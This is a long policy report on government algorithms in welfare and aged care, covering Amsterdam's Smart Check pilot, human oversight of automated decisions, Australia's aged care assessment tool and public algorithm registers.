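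The example council's tool would have the same problem. Suppose that 1 per cent of claims are wrong in one group and 4 per cent in another, and that in both groups the tool catches 70 per cent of the wrong claims and flags 8.8 per cent of the correct ones. Then 7 per cent of the flags in the first group are right, compared with 25 per cent in the second. The council could make the first group's flags more reliable by requiring a higher score before the tool flags a claim, but the tool would then miss more of that group's errors.

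Amsterdam chose the second measure in the table because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was reasonable, but no measure could fix the underlying data, in which "worth investigating" was an official's judgement that the city admitted was subjective.

#### A bias that reversed

The first test was close to a shadow run. The city applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

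The city also checked its caseworkers, which few public bodies do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases worth investigating counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less if not, and the team did the reverse for cases that needed no investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model did 20 per cent better than caseworkers in internal tests. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than its staff did. But the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked at, had grown.

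In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people, so the score that triggered a flag was probably too low, which would explain the excess of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but chance may have contributed. If, for example, the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of the women. Chance could produce a gap of that size in such a sample.

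Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register entry fits the second account better because it describes officials checking applications after the model had labelled them. A second shadow run with the corrected model would have let the city compare the model with caseworkers without affecting applicants.

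Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with so much bias. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why Amsterdam stopped sooner

Amsterdam had data scientists, outside advisers, control of its own code and several years, and still failed to build a fair model. Those resources did let it gather the evidence to stop within months of the first live application, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years.

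Rotterdam's team was also skilled, and its blind trial was better than Amsterdam's pilot in one respect, because it had a control group. But the trial was set up to count as a success if high scorers produced more hits than randomly chosen recipients, and a model can meet that condition while flagging one group far more than another. Amsterdam's team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct the bias. Timing probably helped Amsterdam too, because the childcare benefits scandal became national news while the city was designing its model, two years after Rotterdam had started using its own.

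Few small councils could spend €535,000 to learn that a model does not work. Small councils can still decide, before the first test, how many false flags and how large a gap between groups would make them reject the tool. Setting these limits costs almost nothing, and it is much harder to do honestly after seeing the results.

### Whether to build such models at all

The officials' best argument for trying the model was that the existing process was also unfair. Harry Bodaar, a city adviser and former fraud investigator, said that a needless investigation could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people". A team can at least measure a model's bias and try to correct it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending the pilot was also a decision, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Amsterdam promised a report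 on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

The Participation Council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the group had always said so, but she did not think this justified adding a computer system that might also discriminate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, where the bias would be hard to detect. The sample sizes above suggest that bias in such groups would indeed be hard to detect.

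The 3 per cent figure understates what the model could have found, because it was also meant to detect honest mistakes. But when real cases are rare, many people come under suspicion for each one. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government algorithms, would allow such profiling only under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, adds that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened. A shadow run partly addresses this problem, because discrimination shows up in the results before it affects anyone's benefit.

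Testing cannot resolve the objection that a city should not treat people as suspects because they resemble others who broke the rules. That is a political question, and Amsterdam's elected council never voted on it. Council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

Some opponents wanted the cities to put the same effort into helping people. In a letter to Rotterdam's council, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city to stop profiling welfare recipients and help them with their paperwork. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Wrongly flagging someone would then do much less harm, because it would usually lead to an unnecessary offer of help.

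## Giving staff the time and power to overrule the system

Most of the example council's flags would be false, so much depends on the official who reviews each one. Officials can override the system well only if they know why it flagged the case, have time to look into it and will not suffer for disagreeing.

European Union data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. An agency cannot avoid this restriction by having an official approve every result without reading it. In 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority published guidance on what makes human intervention meaningful, covering the reviewers, the design of the technology, the working process and the governance around it. Time pressure, lack of knowledge or a confusing screen can reduce a review to a formality.

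In the earlier cases, staff were involved, but the results were the same as if they had not been. Dutch benefits officials could not see why the model had flagged a parent, the officer on Deanna Amato's Robodebt file had to follow the manual, and Michigan's examiners applied the same logic trees as the software.

Training should include examples of the tool's own mistakes, because officials who have only seen it work will not know what a false flag looks like. Penalties for disagreeing with the tool are usually informal, such as extra paperwork. If officials must write a justification to reject a flag but can accept it with one click, those who are tired and have a daily target will accept it. The council can make the two choices equal by asking for a short reason for either one.

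### Whether people correct machines

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also thought the policies do harm by making faulty tools look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to whoever signed the decision. He proposed instead that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed human oversight works, and that the public should have a say before the tool goes live.

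The experimental evidence for automation bias in government is weaker than its reputation suggests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it is the usual explanation for failed reviews. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) describe three experiments they ran in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs using a prediction that conflicted with other information in the file. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

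The first experiment, with 605 participants, found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. The second, with 904, found none either, but its participants showed selective adherence, meaning they followed advice from either source more readily when it fit a stereotype about the person's group. The third repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and found neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, though officials may also have known which answer would look good.

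These results do not show that officials check enough, because people who defer equally to a machine and to an expert may be deferring too much to both. Selective adherence is the more worrying finding for a benefits office. An official who corrects the tool's mistakes more readily for some groups than for others would add a bias that testing the software alone could not detect.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested oversight more directly. They had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending choices with an AI's advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues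 called for guidance on when to override the AI.

A field study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible child neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where going against it needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what they had heard on the call and with the family's records. The study covered one county and one fault, but I would expect the same in a benefits office.

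Reviewers should have information from sources other than the tool, such as the tenancy agreement or a conversation with the claimant.

### Australia's aged care assessment tool

Skilled staff who use Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) have the information about each person but no authority to overrule the system. The tool helps decide how much government-funded support an older person gets to keep living at home. A trained assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns a classification, which sets the funding, and another assigns a priority, which affects how long the person waits.

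Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* points out that the common comparison with Robodebt is inexact, because Robodebt sent out debt notices without anyone looking at the individual case. The health department also insists that the tool is not AI because it follows fixed rules, but neither point helps a person whose result is wrong.

The fullest primary record is the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of papers released under freedom-of-information law. According to these papers, the classification algorithm has three layers, which cover in turn what the person can do, how well their needs are already met, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities. The aged care rules set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression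 equations, or statistical formulas fitted to past assessments.

#### What the trial tested

The tool grew out of a 2021 royal commission on aged care, which recommended a single assessment process. In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial that collected 22,002 assessments. It then asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system.

Taylor Fry mainly reviewed a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining funding. It advised that such systems should operate "without direct funding implications for a period" before full use, which is close to a shadow run. It did not examine the modelling, and its scope excluded whether the system could replace a human decision-maker. It also noted that assessors rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department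 reminded them of the tests' importance.

Critics often say the tool was never trialled, while the government cites hundreds of thousands of assessments, but they are talking about different things. The 2023 trial tested the questions, and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed later changes to the algorithm. The version that now decides people's funding had no live trial of its own, as officials confirmed to a Senate committee, according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a statement from The Nationals, an opposition party. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that no outside expert had audited the results. Senator David Pocock described the missing test, in which clinicians would independently assess a group of older people and compare their conclusions with the algorithm's.

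Blair Comley, the department's secretary, replied that there was "a very significant line of sight" between the final algorithm and the earlier validation. He argued that checking each step of development can replace a single evaluation at the end. That may be reasonable for small adjustments, but he also said it was difficult to quantify how similar the final and tested versions were.

#### How the override disappeared

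Liao recounts in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised assessors an override. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided to remove it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Assessors apparently did not learn of this until much later.

In late October 2025, days before the tool became mandatory, the department prepared talking points for calls to the assessment organisations. For ongoing home support, the tool's result "must be accepted by the assessor". The software still had an override button, but assessors could use it only to recommend something else, such as short-term restorative care, end-of-life care or a place in a residential home. They could not move a person from level 3 to level 4. The department's prepared answers confirmed there would be no exception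 for First Nations people, although assessors could use culturally appropriate tests.

The department's reason was that the aged care rules prescribe the criteria for each level so tightly that nobody may approve a different one. This seems to be a fair reading, but the government wrote the rules after deciding to remove the override. An official called an assessment delegate still formally makes the decision, but has nothing to decide once the answers are in the system.

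The department also planned to monitor overrides and use "contract management activities" to raise any that broke the guidance, though it promised a supportive approach at first. Most of the organisations on those calls depend on the department for their work. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* puts the assessment contracts at $1.5 billion over five years. An assessor with a good reason to use even a permitted override might hesitate if the department, as their employer's largest customer, could raise each one with the employer.

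#### What the reviews show

An older person who disagrees with the classification can ask the department to reconsider it within 28 days. Liao reports 989 review requests between November 2025 and about early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. That is roughly ten times as many per month. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
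|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not specified | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

The department either confirmed or changed the decision in 224 review requests, and it changed 59 per cent of those decisions. This high rate cannot be treated as the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and to persist with it. The number of requests is also a poor guide to the tool's errors, since it may have risen partly because of publicity, and many frail people will never complain.

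Other evidence of error is mostly anecdotal. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers benefit from higher funding, so someone independent should check these examples. Pocock told the Senate about a man with severely impaired sight who could reach the toilet because he knew the layout of his house. The algorithm treated him as mobile and continent and gave him level 2, although he couldn't see which medicines he was taking. Pocock thought any experienced clinician would have chosen level 4. If his account is right, the algorithm may have produced the wrong result from answers that were all true, a kind of mistake that an assessor in the room can catch.

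Another criticism of the tool, made in an Aged Care Insite article, is that no study has examined how well the combined result of its 11 validated tests predicts the services people go on to need. The article also argues that the tests' individual errors compound. This criticism is weaker because, although the errors might compound, errors in different tests can also partly cancel out.

The department has tended to blame the people entering the data when results are wrong, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Some errors surely start with data entry, but blaming staff leaves assessors responsible for results they have no power to change, much as Green feared.

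#### The case for a binding result

The government defends the algorithm on grounds of consistency and equity. The department says it ensures that two people with the same needs get the same funding, whichever assessor visits them. This argument deserves more weight than its opponents give it. An assessor who has just spent an hour with a struggling person has good reason to be generous and does not have to find the money. Since aged care funding is limited, generosity to one person can lengthen the wait for another, and articulate families might be better at persuading assessors to be generous.

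Sam Rae, the aged care minister, claimed that restoring the override would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, called these claims unsubstantiated. If the cost figures are even roughly right, the government expects assessors to disagree with the algorithm very often, and always or nearly always to give people more support. That could mean that assessors are too generous or that the algorithm gives people too little. The comparison Pocock asked for would help show which.

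Consistency is also less valuable than it sounds, since an algorithm that ignored blindness would treat all blind people consistently. The department could have limited inconsistency in other ways, such as by requiring written reasons, having a second clinician approve any change of more than one level, and checking a sample of overrides in both directions.

By forbidding overrides, the department also lost evidence that would have been easy to collect. If assessors could record the level they would have chosen, even with no effect on the funding, the department would have thousands of comparisons between the algorithm and trained staff. It could see whether they disagreed mostly about, for example, people with dementia or people in one region, and decide whether to change the algorithm or retrain the assessors.

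#### A year of concessions

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In early June the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly failed to identify how urgently they needed help. The government also ordered a three-month review, but Egan (2026) reported in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* that it would not consider human oversight.

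That month the government also made it easier to correct a completed assessment. According to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026), if a second assessment gives a different result, the assessor's manager decides which is more appropriate. HelloCare says there was previously no simple way to fix mistakes, although the department's talking points from 2025 say a delegate could request a correction within 42 days. Either way, staff could change only the answers, so an assessor who is sure that the level is wrong has an incentive to find an answer to revise to get a better one. The records would then become less accurate, and the algorithm would look better than it is.

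By early July the Senate had passed a bill from the opposition's Anne Ruston, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understated a person's needs or priority, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow reassessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025. It still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. Before the Senate vote, Rae promised instead that a delegate would be able to refer a case to the department's secretary, who could use discretion. Egan reported that Rae expected this to help only a few people whose needs the tool captured poorly.

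The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings. The law still gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate. The public could not tell how answers led to results, and the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, to explain automated decisions and to have a body audit them. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong.

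The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true, because outsiders can examine a formula only if its owner discloses enough about it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's findings. It was not yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

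The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

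How much the new route helps will depend on its capacity. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the ANAO. If delegates referred 1 per cent of those cases, someone would have to decide over 1,100 of them, more than the 989 review requests the department received in the tool's first seven months. Letting the delegate already handling the file override the tool would be much quicker.

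### What review costs the example council

Even if a council gives its officials full authority to overrule the system, it still has to pay for the time they need to review claims. The example council's tool flags 4,000 claims a year, which take 3,000 hours to review at 45 minutes each. An official has about 1,400 hours a year for casework after leave, training and meetings, so the council needs about 2.1 full-time officials. A manager under pressure might allow five minutes per claim rather than 45.

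The table compares the two. The share of false flags that officials catch is an assumption, chosen to show how the sums work.

| | 45 minutes per flag | 5 minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 3,000 hours | 333 hours |
| Full-time officials | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| What the official can do | Read the file, check the documents, phone the claimant, write down reasons | Read the summary on the screen and accept or reject it |
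| Share of false flags caught | 90% | 20% |
| False flags that remain | 344 | 2,752 |

On these assumptions, the longer review takes an extra 2,667 hours and spares 2,408 more people from wrongful suspicion, which is a little over an hour per person. With the shorter review, the council would still spend some of that time on complaints and appeals from people it had wrongly pursued.

If the council can afford only one reviewer, it should have the tool flag fewer claims. One official can properly review about 1,870 a year, so the council could raise the score that triggers a flag until the tool flags no more than that. The council would miss some errors, but so would an official who spends five minutes on each claim. Even the 333 hours in the last column would be enough for 444 proper reviews.

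The council can also check whether officials are genuinely reviewing the flags. Its tests showed that about 86 per cent of flags are false, so officials should be rejecting most of them. If they reject only 10 per cent, they are accepting at least 3,040 false flags. A low override rate would be less alarming for a tool whose flags were usually right, so the council needs its test results to interpret the rate.

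A more direct check is to mix 100 flagged claims with known answers into the ordinary work each year, without telling officials which they are. At 45 minutes each, this takes 75 hours, or about two weeks of one person's time. If officials fail to spot many of the wrongly flagged claims, the council should look first at their caseload and at what the screen shows them.

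## Publishing systems in an algorithm register

Some governments list the systems they use in a public algorithm register, so that people know the systems exist and can question them. Each entry gives the system's purpose, data, safeguards and owner. Suzie Kewal, who heads algorithm policy at the Dutch interior ministry, says in Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) that a register also gives regulators a starting point for checking whether an agency works carefully.

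### How officials make an entry

Most of the work comes before anyone writes a register entry. According to the Dutch housing ministry, the Ministerie van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening, an organisation first has to list all its algorithms and decide which ones belong in the register. Dutch ministries start with category A, which covers high-risk systems as the European Union's AI Act defines them. Category B covers other "impactful" algorithms, and category C covers anything else an organisation has a reason to publish.

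A project group at the Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) helps agencies write their entries in plain Dutch and organises two publication rounds a year. An agency that waits for the next round could run a new system for almost six months before the public hears of it.

It can be hard for public bodies to identify all the algorithms they use. In 2023 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it did not know how many high-risk algorithms central government used, and that the register should provide the answer. But a register contains only the systems that someone has reported. Amsterdam was a pioneer of registers, yet its auditors found that the city had no good overview of its algorithms, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes*.

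### What a reader can learn from one entry

Stichting Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that exchanges data for Dutch municipalities, checks whether people on social assistance own more than the rules allow. The summary of this check in the Algorithm Register states that assets can affect a benefit and that the foundation sends the municipality a signal if a person is over the limit. It also lists the check as "impactful" and "in use", and names the type of impact assessment. An impact assessment is a structured study, made before a system is used, of whom it may harm and how to prevent that harm.

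The register's full template also has fields for data, legal basis, human role and contact. An agency can fill in most of these truthfully and still tell the reader very little.

- **Data.** For this check the data are people's assets. A claimant would also want to know how old the figures are, because someone who has since spent their savings would still look ineligible.
- **Legal basis.** An agency can cite a law that doesn't clearly permit the system. Bagchi (2025), in *AVG Onderzoek*, a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, read the internal papers for Smart Check, Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model. They relied on a general duty to investigate entitlement, which they admitted the law described only in outline. In the minutes of another Amsterdam project, which aimed to reduce poverty, staff said they were still looking for a legal basis.
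- **Human role.** The municipality receives the signal and has to decide what to do. That is also true of an office where staff have five minutes per case.
- **Impact assessment.** The summary gives the type, a data protection impact assessment, but not what it found. In Amsterdam's general entry on software that recognises shapes, such as waste on the street, the Algorithm Register shows only "Field not filled in".
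- **Contact.** The first municipal registers named the department and the person responsible. A general council address would be much less useful.

A claimant who gets a letter about their savings could learn from the entry that the asset check exists, and ask whether it prompted the letter. The entry can't show whether the software flagged them. A letter from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) lists safeguards for risk selection, including that a person can find out about the selection when a decision follows. A council could provide this safeguard cheaply by naming the register entry in its decision letters.

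A register entry gives a journalist a lead, particularly on which documents to request. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper, describes registers as "transparency gateways" for this reason. But neither a journalist nor an auditor could work out from the asset-check summary how many of the foundation's signals are false.

An auditor could find missing systems by comparing the register with the council's contracts and payments, and could look more closely at entries with empty fields. Checking whether an entry is true requires access to the system itself. The journalists in Rotterdam needed that access to contradict the city's entry about age.

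### From eight entries to 1,450

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first municipal registers on 28 September 2020. Saidot, a Finnish company, built both. Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system for managing library books, while Amsterdam listed automated parking control, a tool that sorts complaints about public spaces and a model that estimates the chance of an illegal holiday rental, according to The Next Web (2020). Both registers were voluntary, and the cities promised to add more systems.

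The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022. It grew slowly at first, and the municipality of Waalwijk became the 100th organisation to publish only in March 2024. The register had 675 entries in January 2025, when Amsterdam merged its own register into it, and over 1,300 in April 2026. By 5 June 2026 there were 1,450, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The interior ministry wants 1,600 by the end of the year.

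Official statements attribute these entries to more than 500 organisations, but that figure includes organisations that have joined the register without publishing anything. On the June dashboard, 148 of the country's 342 municipalities had no entries. Of these, 58 had not joined, and the other 90 had joined but published nothing. Only two of the 25 regional health services had published an entry.

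The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, says that smaller organisations more often lag behind because they have little capacity left to manage the technology once they have introduced it. That is probably true on average, but the dashboard shows exceptions. Asten, a municipality of about 17,000 people, had 13 entries, while Zwolle and Maastricht, each with more than 120,000, had none. Asten may have listed minor tools that other places leave out, but a lack of staff is still a weak excuse for cities the size of Zwolle and Maastricht.

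A municipality with no entries in the register may have no dangerous algorithms to report. IJsselstein, a town near Utrecht, has not joined the register, and an audit by the consultancy Dialogic (2024) found only a few algorithms there, all simple decision rules. Joint bodies or outside parties ran most of them on the town's behalf. But residents looking for those systems under the town's name would find nothing.

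### What the register leaves out

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, of which only 5 per cent were in the algorithm register. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and did not know whether 35 per cent of those in use met expectations.

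The 5 per cent figure makes coverage look worse than it was. Not every AI system has to go in the register. The 433 systems included 167 experiments and 141 that the organisations had already ended, and about two-thirds mainly served internal processes. According to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), 120 were in regular use, and these mattered most. Five per cent of 433 is about 22 systems, so even if all 22 were in regular use, the register covered only about 18 per cent of the systems in that group. That is still poor, though the survey predates most of the register's growth.

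Bagchi counted the register entries of the ten largest municipalities, then used freedom-of-information law to request the impact assessments for any system that profiled people or detected fraud in welfare and enforcement. The table adds the June 2026 counts from the dashboard.

| City | Entries in 2025 | Entries in June 2026 | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | 69 | Released documents three to four months late |
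| Rotterdam | 18 | 28 | Released some after seven months, without telling her |
| The Hague | 37 | 43 | Nothing after more than six months |
| Utrecht | 41 | 45 | Released documents three to four months late |
| Eindhoven | 2 | 6 | Said it used no such systems |
| Groningen | 15 | 15 | Released documents within weeks |
| Tilburg | 13 | 13 | Had no impact assessments |
| Almere | 1 | 15 | Said it used no such systems |
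| Breda | 0 | 2 | Nothing after more than six months |
| Nijmegen | 0 | 4 | Released documents on time |

Eindhoven at first said that the request was too large and that only one employee knew about the algorithms in question. A month later it said it had no such algorithms. Although the cities have the most staff of any Dutch municipalities, many struggled even to identify which high-impact systems they used.

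Breda is the clearest case of a harmful omission. It had no entries when Bagchi counted, even though journalists at Follow the Money had revealed in 2024 that the city searched data on residents of poor neighbourhoods for fraud and organised crime, and then made intrusive home visits. The city knew it had no legal basis for this and ignored its own data protection officer. Rotterdam's audit office identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms, more than three times the number of entries that Bagchi found.

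Some gaps come from unclear rules. Nearly all municipalities run parking checks and use face recognition for passports, but only some register these systems, because each municipality decides for itself whether a system is high-risk.

### Whether registers change behaviour

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, welcomed the first two registers soon after their launch. He argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* that they presented AI as an ordinary utility, which cities should govern like any other service. He also thought they would improve conduct. "It does not matter whether anyone actually will check the registers," he wrote, because an official who knows that somebody may be watching will think twice about what to deploy.

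Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that the registers contained mostly uncontroversial systems and omitted the most harmful uses of AI, in welfare and policing. Amsterdam's register covered only the city's own systems, which excluded the police's facial recognition trials there. The city also removed two entries in 2021, including one for a camera system that monitored social distancing, and Cath and Jansen could not tell why. They called the result "ethics theater" because listing harmless tools makes government AI look harmless and distracts from whether a city should use it at all.

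Part of this criticism is out of date. Amsterdam and Rotterdam have both published entries for welfare-fraud models, although Cath and Jansen thought cities were unlikely ever to list their most sensitive systems. The national register also includes a series of benefit checks, one of which is the asset check. In June 2026 the register had 41 entries classed as high-risk AI, 653 as impactful and 757 as "other".

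The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Floridi wrote that openness may not be enough to build trust and that public feedback needs "real teeth". Kewal calls registration "just the starting point". Neither presents a register as a substitute for enforcement, although a government short of money might be tempted to use it as one.

A bigger problem with Floridi's argument about being watched is that a voluntary register exposes only the systems an agency chooses to list, so an official with something to hide can leave it out. Breda went ahead against the advice of its own data protection officer, and an optional web page seems unlikely to have stopped it. Few people are watching in any case. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), from the Dutch data protection authority, found that local councillors doubted their own knowledge of AI and that only a few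 local audit offices had looked into AI, and only sporadically.

*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) provides the best evidence on how people use the Dutch register. Nieuwenhuizen interviewed 27 people from public bodies, oversight authorities and watchdog groups and analysed 33 policy documents. She found that public bodies disclosed selectively and that neither the authorities nor the watchdogs considered the register useful. But she also found signs that having to describe a system might discipline the organisation that runs it, though interviews can't show how large this effect is. She concluded that the register was "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". This partly supports Floridi, though the benefit comes from filling in the form and not from the chance that a stranger will read it. Lisette Kalshoven, an official at Amsterdam, similarly says that openness pushes the city to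 keep checking its own processes.

The clearest test of a register would be an entry that led someone to find and correct an error. The best-known Dutch corrections started outside the register. Journalists prompted the minister to halt the student finance agency's fraud algorithm, and the data protection authority had to inspect the tax authority's computers to learn how it used nationality.

### Making publication compulsory

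Bagchi wants to make the Dutch register mandatory and require municipalities to publish their impact assessments. The interior ministry examined a legal duty to register and decided against it for now. In an internal memo, *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025), it argued that a law would slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and require expensive supervision. The minister responsible told parliament in a *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that he preferred standards that auditors could check and had asked the government's audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries.

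The British experience casts doubt on the claim that compulsion causes delay. In November 2021, the UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template with a public collection of completed records. Two and a half years later, the collection held about six records. The government then made the standard compulsory for central departments, and 53 more records followed in 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By April 2026 there were 125, as reported in *Designing transparency for government AI*. The government used policy rather than legislation, which avoided the delay the Dutch ministry feared. A central team also helped public bodies write their records, so compulsion may not explain the whole increase.

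The British duty covers central departments and arm's-length bodies, public organisations that work at some distance from ministers. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other public bodies, including councils, to take part. It also allows exemptions where publication might harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people to game a process. A fraud-detection tool could plausibly qualify on all three grounds.

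New York City tried to take stock of its algorithms earlier, with a task force in 2017. The Living Library's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency* recounts that some members later complained they could not get information about the systems city agencies used. Local Law 35, a 2022 city law, now requires the agencies that hold this information to report their algorithmic tools every year, a duty the task force could not impose.

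#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires public bodies to register their use of high-risk AI in an EU database, most of which is public. Systems that help decide who gets a benefit, or who has to pay one back, generally count as high-risk. The duties for such systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

A public body must first decide whether its system is high-risk, and the Court of Audit warned that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower category. Simple software that follows rules written by people also falls outside the Act's definition of AI. Robodebt's averaging would probably not have counted as AI, and neither would many of the benefit checks that Dutch municipalities now register voluntarily. If municipalities treat the EU database as the only list that matters, the public could know less about ordinary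 benefits software than it does today.

#### Australia's privacy law

From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The Law Council of Australia's *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) sets out three conditions, all of which must apply:

1. A computer program makes the decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
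2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

Robodebt would have met all three. But a privacy policy has to describe only the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. Human Services could have complied by writing that it used software and tax records to calculate debts, without mentioning averaging. The wording also leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and the privacy regulator was still consulting on its guidance in July 2026. The Law Council wants binding rules requiring agencies to publish their automation arrangements and tell the people affected. The government has separately proposed a public register.

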